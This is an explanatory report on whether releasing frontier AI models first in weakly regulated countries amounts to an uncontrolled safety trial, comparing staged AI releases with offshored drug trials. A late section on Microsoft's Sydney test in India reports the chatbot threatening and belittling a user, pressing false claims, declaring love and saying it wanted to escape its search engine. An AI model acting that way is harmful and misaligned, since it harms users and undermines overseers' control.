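# Releasing frontier AI models first in countries with weak oversight: is it an uncontrolled safety trial?

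## What are staged deployment, weak oversight and an offshored trial?

Staged deployment is the release of an AI system to successively larger or different groups of users, with a chance to change or stop it between stages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all release frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) this way at least sometimes. One purpose is to learn what goes wrong while few people have the system. These early users bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. If they live in a country where no authority checks the system, hears about injuries or can order a halt, the release begins to resemble a medical experiment in a place with loose rules. Drug companies have been accused of running such experiments since around the 1990s, when they began moving large numbers of clinical trials out of the United States and Western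 Europe.

### Why developers release in stages

OpenAI set the pattern for staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues whatever text a user gives it). In February it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and held back the rest for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI staged the release because bigger models write more convincingly, so findings from a smaller one could help it decide whether to release the next.

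Between releases, Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model, and OpenAI's staff watched online forums for signs of abuse. The staff found some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and no clear sharing of malicious code. This is weak evidence of safety, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, because the best-resourced groups do not plan in public forums. Meanwhile, students had replicated GPT-2 on their own, so withholding it was becoming less effective.

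*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, described the GPT-2 release as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. A stage can end early by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, the parameters that let anyone run a model on their own machines. The weights leaked after 12 days.

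From 2020, OpenAI put less emphasis on withholding models and more on learning from their release. It opened GPT-3 to developers and researchers in June of that year, and later wrote that it had learned things about abuse from real-world use that it could not have learned otherwise. OpenAI calls this approach "iterative deployment", meaning that it gradually releases increasingly capable AI and studies how people use it. In a comment to a US government agency, it repeated a line from 2023, "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest defence of the approach. It argues that if AI progress came as one sudden leap, developers could prepare only by treating today's models with extreme caution. If progress comes in small steps, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather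 than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the second-listed author of the GPT-2 report, objected. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its history and said that the post biased it towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. On Brundage's reading, iterative deployment puts the burden of proof on people who doubt that a model is safe, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe enough for the next group of people.

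The newest form of staging is trusted access, the release of a model only to vetted organisations or people. It spread in 2026 because models had become good at finding software flaws, which helps attackers as much as defenders. In April OpenAI announced a variant of its model for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to a handful of organisations, but less than three months later it released a version with added safeguards to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In late October Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of "cyber defenders" (Constantin, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, 2026). It planned to widen that group through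 a programme whose members pass a background check and accept logging of their use (KIberblick, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Paying subscribers, developers and businesses got the model on November 10, 13 days after the announcement. GPT-2's staged release took nine months, and the shorter interval leaves little time for the research that staging is supposed to allow.

These releases differ in what the developer varies from stage to stage, and there are four main options:

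- The number of users. A company opens a feature to a small share of accounts and raises the share if nothing breaks.
- The type of user, as with Carbon's security teams.
- The features. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model: everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. GPT-2's four sizes come closest to this kind.
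- The country. Microsoft, for instance, tried an early chat feature for its Bing search engine in India before the worldwide launch.

Companies mix these freely. Google offered Carbon in Search to adult subscribers in "supported countries", with daily limits, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

The choice matters because it determines who bears the early risk. A bank's security team knows it is handling something new and has the staff to cope. Such trusted access mainly protects outsiders from the model's users, whereas the rules of a drug trial mainly protect the people who take the drug. People in a random one per cent of accounts lack the security team's preparation, but they are at least spread across many legal systems. Staging by country puts all the early users under one set of laws, so how well people are protected depends heavily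 on what those laws require.

### Three tests of oversight

A weak-oversight jurisdiction is a country or state where no public body must review an AI system before release, must be told when it causes serious harm, or has the practical power to stop its use.

Three questions test a country's oversight. The first is whether someone outside the company must review the system before release. A review that the developer may decline does not count. The second is whether the company must report serious harm. Without that duty, officials depend on journalists, lawsuits and whatever the company chooses to publish. The third is whether a public body can stop the system. Legal authority alone may not be enough, since a regulator with full legal powers can still struggle to enforce them against a company whose staff and servers are all abroad.

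Weak oversight is a matter of degree, because a place can pass one test and fail another. It is also not the same as poverty. The United States in June 2026 shows both points. President Trump signed an executive order that set up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that participation was voluntary, so on paper the order did not meet the test of review. Yet in the same month, Anthropic took two models offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. The government could clearly stop a release. But officials were worried about hackers and critical networks, and a government that acts quickly on national security may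 have no comparable procedure for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

### How a clinical trial works

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people according to a written plan called the protocol. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial, pays for it and is responsible for it.

New drugs are tested in phases, and *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* (Kermanimojarad, 2020) gives the usual size of each. Phase I tests safety on up to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase II tests the drug on 100 to 500 patients who have the disease. Phase III usually involves thousands, and sponsors use it to weigh benefit against risk across different populations and doses, often by comparing the drug with the standard of care, the treatment patients would otherwise receive. The sponsor then applies to a regulator, such as the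 US Food and Drug Administration, for permission to sell the drug. Phase IV studies follow approval and look for problems that appear only in wide use. The median trial lasts 1.6 years in phase I, 2.9 in phase II and 3.8 in phase III. Only about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter trials win approval, so the order of the phases matters because it limits how many people take a drug before it fails.

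Several safeguards protect trial participants. An ethics committee, independent of the sponsor, must approve the protocol before anyone enrols. Each participant gives informed consent, which means agreeing voluntarily after understanding the trial's purpose, its risks and the right to leave. During the trial, doctors record every adverse event, meaning any harm to a participant after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. An event is "serious" if it involves death, danger to life, hospital care or lasting disability. The definition of an adverse event deliberately leaves out causation because a doctor with one patient who has had a heart attack usually cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Someone who can compare heart attacks among people who took the drug and people who did not has a much better chance of telling.

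In large or risky trials, an independent data monitoring board sees the results for each group as they accumulate, while the patients and their doctors typically do not know who is getting which treatment. The board can recommend ending the trial early, often because the data have met a stopping rule, which is a condition fixed in advance for halting the trial. Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for designing, running and reporting trials, sets out the duties of those involved.

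These protections were a response to research scandals. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, connect the main codes of research ethics, from the Nuremberg Code of 1947 to the Belmont principles of 1978, with abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US public health researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. They draw three principles from the codes: respect for persons, beneficence (more good than harm) and justice. Justice means that the risks of research should be spread across society and not placed on whichever group is easiest to use. It is the hardest of the three to uphold in trials abroad.

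### Why sponsors moved trials abroad

An offshored trial is one that a sponsor runs in one country mainly for its own benefit or to support a drug approval in another. Sponsors have moved trials abroad to save money, since phase III alone takes about 29 per cent of the industry's research spending, and to finish sooner, because a drug earns nothing until it reaches the market. They have also looked for patients who had never taken another medicine for their condition, since earlier treatment makes the results harder to interpret. Some countries also had lighter rules, or enforced theirs less.

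Kermanimojarad argues that researchers have overrated cost and that a shortage of volunteers at home was the main driver. Of the multicentre trials that two leading British medical journals published in 2000 and 2001, 51 per cent reported trouble recruiting. At one university in Oregon, a third of the studies that ended between 2005 and 2009 had enrolled one participant or none. These figures show that recruiting at home was hard, but not that this outweighed the other motives, and a narrative review, which selects its literature by judgement, cannot really settle whether it did. The motives also overlap, since patients with no other route to a doctor enrol faster and cost less, and a lenient ethics committee saves months. Fernández-González (2023), in *Registering transparency*, treats them as one process, in which demand for larger samples and cheaper, faster recruiting pushed trials towards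 developing countries with weaker regulation. Sponsors often hired contract research organisations, firms that run trials for a fee, and it became harder to hold anyone to account for reporting what happened.

Trials run abroad were not always in weakly regulated countries, though. According to figures that Kermanimojarad cites, 45 per cent of participants in cancer trials between 2005 and 2015 were in Europe, 36 per cent in North America and 8 per cent in Asia. The riskiest step did not always move abroad either. In India, 60 per cent of trials were in phases III and IV and only 5 per cent in phase I, so most came after the drug's first use in humans. The suspicion about AI companies is harsher in this respect, because it concerns where they release first.

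The worst cases are called ethics dumping, which means doing research abroad that would be barred or restricted at home. The European Commission introduced the term in 2013 in connection with Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, and later funded a project that wrote a code of conduct for research in poor settings. The term covers both researchers who deliberately exploit gaps in the rules and those who don't know what local people need protection from.

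Mohamed and colleagues apply the idea to software, specifically to organisations that test early versions of predictive systems on real users in other countries, either because those countries lack safeguards for data or because the test would be illegal at home. A test that would be illegal at home is ethics dumping in the strict sense. It is less clear what to call it when a company releases a chatbot early in a country with few rules but could lawfully have released it at home. Much of the argument about AI concerns releases of this second kind.

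### The question in testable form

Whether such a release amounts to an uncontrolled safety trial depends on four things that an outsider can, at least in principle, check.

The comparison between a staged release and an offshored trial depends on who is exposed first, what those people are told and who counts the harm. Comparing launch dates by country against the three tests of oversight would show whether people in weakly regulated places get systems earlier than others do. A trial participant learns the purpose and the risks before agreeing, while a user might learn that the product is an early version, or might learn nothing. The nearest AI counterpart of an adverse event in a trial is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Somebody therefore has to establish a causal link before the event counts, and often only the developer has the records to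 do so.

The last question is who uses the result. Between 2007 and 2009, 110 of 116 foreign companies running trials in India concentrated on conditions such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease. Those illnesses are common in India, but they are also the ones whose drugs sell in rich countries. Meanwhile, tuberculosis and malaria remained a heavy burden in India. For an AI release, the equivalent evidence would be whether the company fixed the faults its first users found, and whether those users got the repaired version or only later customers did.

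## Do AI companies release first where oversight is weakest?

In the launch dates that researchers have compared, most new models reach the United States and Europe together, and when one market gets a model later, it is usually Europe. If AI companies used countries with loose rules as testing grounds, their models should appear in those countries first. Companies do launch some features first in a few chosen countries, but many of these are rich and have working regulators.

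### Which markets wait

The main evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published in late June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The study covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares access in the European Union and the United Kingdom with access in the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

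Those percentages come to about 41 cases in the EU and 27 in the UK, or 68 in total. The researchers attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, which leaves three without a main cause. Most of the regulatory trouble came from data protection law, especially the question of whether companies may train models on personal data. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was behind most of these delays. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than models that handle only text.

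This matters for the comparison with drug trials because data protection law differs from a safety review. A regulator who asks whether Meta may train a model on Europeans' posts is mainly protecting the people who wrote the posts. The model's users may gain nothing from the wait unless the company happens to fix faults in the meantime. GovAI's figures are therefore decent evidence that rules affect launch dates, but weak evidence that companies avoid places that check for safety. The data show no strong effect from the EU's AI Act, which does deal with safety. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end.

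The delays rarely involved the best model available. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web app for chatting with Claude 3 Opus. Even then, European developers got the model on the same day as Americans through its API, the interface for building products with it.

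Companies also differ a good deal. Meta had the highest rates of the four, delaying or withholding about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. Delays have become less common. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) complained that Europe still lacked OpenAI's video generator Sora and that Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's assistant had all arrived late. GovAI found that none of its four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell widely, or that regulators had made the law's requirements clearer.

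GovAI calls its explanations for the delays tentative. It relied on public sources, and a company that releases late in Europe may blame a regulator rather than admit that it ran short of chips. The gap between the EU and the UK is more persuasive, because the two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the gap to EU regulators, who enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If that is right, companies respond to enforcement and uncertainty as well as to the law's content. Language could also explain a little of the gap, because a model that works in English is ready for the UK.

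The larger problem is that the study covers no low- or middle-income country, so it doesn't show whether people in India, Nigeria or Indonesia got a model before, after or at the same time as Americans. It also counts models, not features, so it would miss a company that launched every model everywhere on the same day but tried out a risky feature in one country.

Avoiding strict countries is also different from seeking out lax ones. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, either before starting or midway, uses the term "regulatory flight" for decisions not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. If a company skips Europe, people everywhere else, including Americans, use the product first. That is quite different from choosing a population because it lacks oversight, as critics accused drug sponsors of doing.

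### Three pilots by OpenAI

If companies choose which countries get a release first, one would expect to see it in feature launches. OpenAI has launched several features in one or a few places before the rest, and three recent cases show how hard it is to infer why.

In November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot of group chats in ChatGPT, in which up to 20 people share a conversation with the chatbot. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is piloting group conversations in ChatGPT*, the pilot covered Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the feature based on early users' feedback before releasing it widely. This is a clear example of staged deployment by country. The feature carries some risk, since anyone with the link can invite others. The chatbot limits sensitive content for the whole group if one member is under 18.

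Light rules are a poor explanation for that list. All four places are wealthy. South Korea had already passed a broad AI law, and both it and Japan belong to an international network for evaluating advanced AI, alongside the EU, the US and the UK. Price doesn't explain the list either. Language might, though this is a guess. In three of the four places, OpenAI could see how the chatbot follows a group conversation in a language other than English, with New Zealand as a small English-speaking comparison. Or OpenAI may have wanted a manageable number of users in countries where people like group messaging.

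OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees, less than $5. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that the company then offered Indian users a free year from November 4. India has few binding rules on AI, but the obvious reasons for starting there are its population of 1.4 billion and incomes that make American prices unrealistic. OpenAI was mostly testing whether people would pay. A cheap plan can still bring in many new users and new kinds of harm, so a company does learn something about safety from it, but the launch isn't a reason to think that an untried system was released first in India. Microsoft's earlier trial of a Bing chat feature there comes closer to that.

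OpenAI introduced advertising in its home country first. On February 9, 2026, it began showing ads in ChatGPT to US adults on the free and Go plans. OpenAI wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "our focus with this test is learning". It kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and promised to "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". In late March it reported that ads had not lowered its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. It took this as grounds to expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By August 11 it had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

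Market size explains this order fairly well, since the US is the richest advertising market and OpenAI's home. OpenAI didn't name India in any of the three rounds, though India would have been an early choice if light rules had been the attraction, given how many people there use the free and Go plans. It named no EU country either, which is consistent with caution about European law, though OpenAI gave no such reason. The ads test is also a good example of staging without outside supervision, since OpenAI itself chose the measures, read the results and decided they were good enough to continue.

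### Oversight in late 2026

The table applies the three tests of oversight to general-purpose models.

| Jurisdiction | Must someone outside the company review the model first? | Must the company report serious harm? | Can a public body stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No. The company assesses its own model and notifies the Commission | Yes, for the most advanced models | Yes, since August 2026 |
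| United States, federal | No. Companies may volunteer for testing | No general duty | In practice yes, on national security grounds |
| United States, state laws | Mostly no. Illinois requires outside evaluation | Yes in California, New York and Illinois, for very severe risks | The new laws have no shutdown provision |
| India | No | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific power |

The EU has the strongest oversight, though it is weaker than a drug regulator's. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes the usual contrast between the EU, which checks products before they go on sale, and the US, which punishes bad conduct afterwards. The contrast is less sharp for frontier models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. They don't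 need anyone's approval to release a model. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta has not signed, asks for outside evaluation, but lets a company skip it if the model resembles one already considered safe or if the company can't find a suitable expert.

Lawmakers have postponed the Act's heavier checks, which apply to "high-risk" uses such as AI in medical devices. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from applying the Act, gives the new dates as December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts medical devices in the later group.

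The power to stop a model is stronger on paper. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can back its powers with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would exceed 9 billion euros for Google's parent company, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office, the Commission body that does this work, has 145 staff, of whom 38 are on its AI safety team, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. That is a small team to oversee companies that release models every few weeks. Still, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's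 first requests for information*.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Mitchell (2026) noted in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that President Trump's June order on vetting models imposes no licensing or pre-clearance. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials finished the details of the testing framework in August, but the White House had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. American users of a new model can't find out what the government tested or what result would have caused concern, whereas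 patients in a drug trial can at least find out that an ethics committee exists and what it is supposed to check.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the government's influence. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. This is effective oversight of a kind, but five Democratic senators complained that they could not see the criteria.

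Several US states have gone further than the federal government. California's law on frontier AI took effect on January 1, 2026, according to eTrade for all, and New York and Illinois have approved similar ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that these laws require developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. They define catastrophic risk narrowly, as around 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Only Illinois requires outside evaluation. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it, and the later laws omit that requirement.

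This could change soon. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterm elections, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to persist but considered a federal standard possible.

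India's oversight is the weakest, largely by choice. The government's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and each industry's regulators, an approach that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls deliberate. The country's data protection rules come into force in phases until 2027. India has set up a safety institute for testing and standards, but foreign companies don't have to submit models to it. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who runs technology at an AI testing firm, asked for a regulator that could investigate incidents and "delay a release if something is not safe". Chetan Mangalwedhe, the head of another company, replied in effect that India mostly uses models made elsewhere, so binding rules should apply to uses such as hiring, credit and insurance. Either proposal would give Indian users more protection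 than they have now.

A country without an AI law can still block or suspend a technology product. India blocked TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, citing security. In 2023, Kenya suspended sign-ups for Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises, after large numbers of Kenyans had enrolled. But both responses were improvised, and Kenya's came after the exposure that a review is meant to prevent.

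### The United States as the first market

By these tests, the United States, usually the first market, is lightly supervised. An American who opens a new chatbot on launch day has no guarantee that anyone outside the company has examined it, and no federal rule requires the company to tell the authorities if the chatbot hurts her. So the claim that companies release first where oversight is weak is partly true, but the people exposed are Americans, not the people that those who make the claim usually have in mind.

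It is harder to say whether weak oversight attracts the companies. All four companies in GovAI's study are based in the United States, a large, wealthy market whose main language their models handle best. They would probably launch there first even under much stricter rules. To separate the effect of oversight from these other influences, we would need a similar market with different rules. The closest available comparison is GovAI's of the EU with the UK, but it covers late releases and provides little evidence about where companies release first.

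The geography also differs from that of an offshored drug trial, in which the sponsor and the participants were in different countries. American users live under the same courts as the company and can vote for the legislators who might regulate it. A user in Lagos or Jakarta who gets the same model on the same day has neither advantage. For people in countries with weak oversight, a simultaneous worldwide launch may therefore be a more common problem than an early local release. They take on the early risk along with everyone else but have fewer ways to get help or force a correction.

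### Trusted access and export controls

Under trusted access, developers release their riskiest models first to companies and agencies that have applied or accepted an invitation, which reverses the order that critics fear. Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. OpenAI did something similar with GPT 5.5 Cyber. The think tank Third Way explains that the aim is to let selected organisations patch their systems sooner.

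The US government then pushed further in the same direction. The June directive that took Mythos and Fable offline was an export control aimed at foreign nationals, and officials approved the first partners for GPT-5.6 one by one, according to Gao. If the directive had worked as written, foreigners would have gotten access last, whether they lived in a country with strict rules or none.

Being an ally with a strong safety institute did not protect Britain from the June withdrawal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on American AI, points out that Britain has its own institute for evaluating models but no frontier developer, and that its users were affected like everyone else. GovAI concluded that American security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation. The interruption did not last, and by November Anthropic had made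 a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available.

Trusted access, however, addresses only part of the worry about unsupervised testing. A bank's security team can discover that a model writes working attack code, but it probably won't discover that the model gives bad medical advice in Hindi or encourages a lonely teenager to stop eating, because it doesn't use the model for those things. Ordinary users are still the first to encounter these harms, at the general release, and in most countries no public body will have checked the model beforehand.

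## Which AI systems have been tried out where the rules were loose?

Microsoft began testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India more than two years before it launched the new AI-powered Bing search engine in the United States. In February 2023, Sydney became famous for insulting and threatening users and, in one case, declaring its love. At least one user in India had complained about similar behaviour nearly eleven weeks before the launch. Several journalists have since reported that Microsoft skipped a safety review, which makes this the closest known case to an early trial of a frontier model in a country with few rules.

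### From India to the United States

The main events were as follows:

- Late 2020: Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India. Public tests inside Bing followed in 2021 in a small number of countries, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023).
- November 23, 2022: A user in India, posting as Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was misbehaving. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week later.
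- December 2022 to January 2023: A second user joined the thread with similar complaints. He said he had had access to the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*.
- February 7, 2023: Microsoft (2023) announced a preview of the new Bing.
- February 16: The New York Times published a column by Roose (2023), *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*.
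- February 17: Microsoft limited the length of chats, as OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported.
- March 14: OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it.

Gupta wrote that Sydney "became rude" after he compared it with a robot called Sofia. When he threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that no one would listen to or believe him, and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what Roose and others saw in February. Futurism reported another exchange from the thread, dated December 5, in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk had bought it. The chatbot told Roose that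 it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to catch such problems early. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, according to a document Microsoft (2023) wrote for the British government's 2023 AI summit. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff then prepared a file for the board on how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, and Microsoft ran a second review of the finished product. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed GPT-4, but gave no date. The date matters because a test on members of the public in India would ordinarily count as a first release.

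In a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and he had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Much of his account was second-hand. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was skeptical, noting that his one specific complaint concerned what "some employees believed" and that Microsoft denied it.

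Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave a fuller account in 2025 in an excerpt from her book about OpenAI. The excerpt mainly explains why the company's directors fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, Hagey reported that Microsoft had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. An independent director learned of the test from an employee after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the same excerpt, adds that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

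The New Yorker returned to the story in April 2026 with an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarized the findings about India. Farrow and Marantz identified the director as Tasha McCauley and wrote that OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

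These three accounts agree that Microsoft bypassed the safety board, but they are not fully independent. They all draw on people from OpenAI, some of whom had fallen out with Altman. McCauley and Toner had both voted to remove him.

### Which model, and why India?

Microsoft has given different answers about the model. In February 2023 its spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models". In 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam doesn't quote the confirmation, so it is weaker evidence than a published statement,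 but it fits what the insiders had said.

If the confirmation is right, Shaw's denial was wrong, but Roulston's statement could still be literally true. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so Microsoft could have begun the tests in 2020 with older models and switched to GPT-4 later without changing the product's name. "Earlier models" would then describe the start of the tests but not the months when Gupta complained.

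It is also unclear how much Altman knew. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's article, thezvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test. Madhyamam writes that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. In the first account, both companies ignored a rule they had written together, while in the second, Microsoft is mostly at fault.

There is no good evidence that Microsoft chose India for its rules. The suspicion is reasonable, since India had no AI law in 2022 and did not pass its data protection act until August 2023. But no American federal law required a safety review of chatbots either, and Microsoft could probably have run the same test lawfully at home. The review that Microsoft reportedly skipped was required by a private agreement, which would have applied equally to a test in Seattle. Ben Schmidt, the information designer who found Gupta's post,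 believed that Microsoft had also tested the chatbot in Indonesia. India has a very large number of people who use English online, which might have been reason enough to test there. Microsoft may also have wanted to keep the chatbot away from American journalists and competitors, but that is a guess.

### What Microsoft learned from the test

Roulston said that the insights from the earlier tests "have helped to inform our work with the new Bing preview". She did not say which insights, and the most important one seems to have been lost. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* quoted a Microsoft manager who tweeted that Sydney ran "in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He also denied receiving any such criticism, but later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some examples.

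The most likely explanation is that nobody passed Gupta's post on to the team that built Sydney, who would then have thought the test was uneventful. Gupta posted on a general support forum, where, according to Schmidt, the Microsoft representative had no idea what was going on. Kokotajlo's account is worse for both companies, because it says that reports of strange behaviour did reach the safety board before the wider launch.

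Even an engineer who had read the thread might not have known what to do, because a few posts from an unknown number of testers cannot show how often a fault occurs, and Gupta's did not reveal the cause. Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, wrote only after the American launch that very long sessions could confuse the model and change its tone. Before the preview, Microsoft and OpenAI had also done extensive red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, but that did not prevent the outbursts either.

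Once Microsoft had identified the cause, it acted quickly. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft could therefore have launched with a limit, with little effect on most searches. Instead, according to Digital Trends, it initially described some of what had happened as a new use for chat, "social entertainment". That description is hard to reconcile with the complaints from India.

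Microsoft executives defended the decision to learn from the public. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, said of the product, "You have to get it out and test it with people". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Mehdi's remark in its criticism of testing "in the wild".

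Scott may well be right about lab testing, since few test plans would include a two-hour conversation about a chatbot's secret wishes. But Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab, in India, and one of the users had described the problem on Microsoft's own website. The test produced useful safety evidence, but Microsoft made little visible use of it. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

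### Three cases from outside language models

The other well-known cases involve a self-driving car, a political consultancy's profiling tools and an iris scanner. None is a frontier language model, so they reveal little about how chatbots fail, but they show how companies have chosen places to try out unproven systems and what happened when a government investigated.

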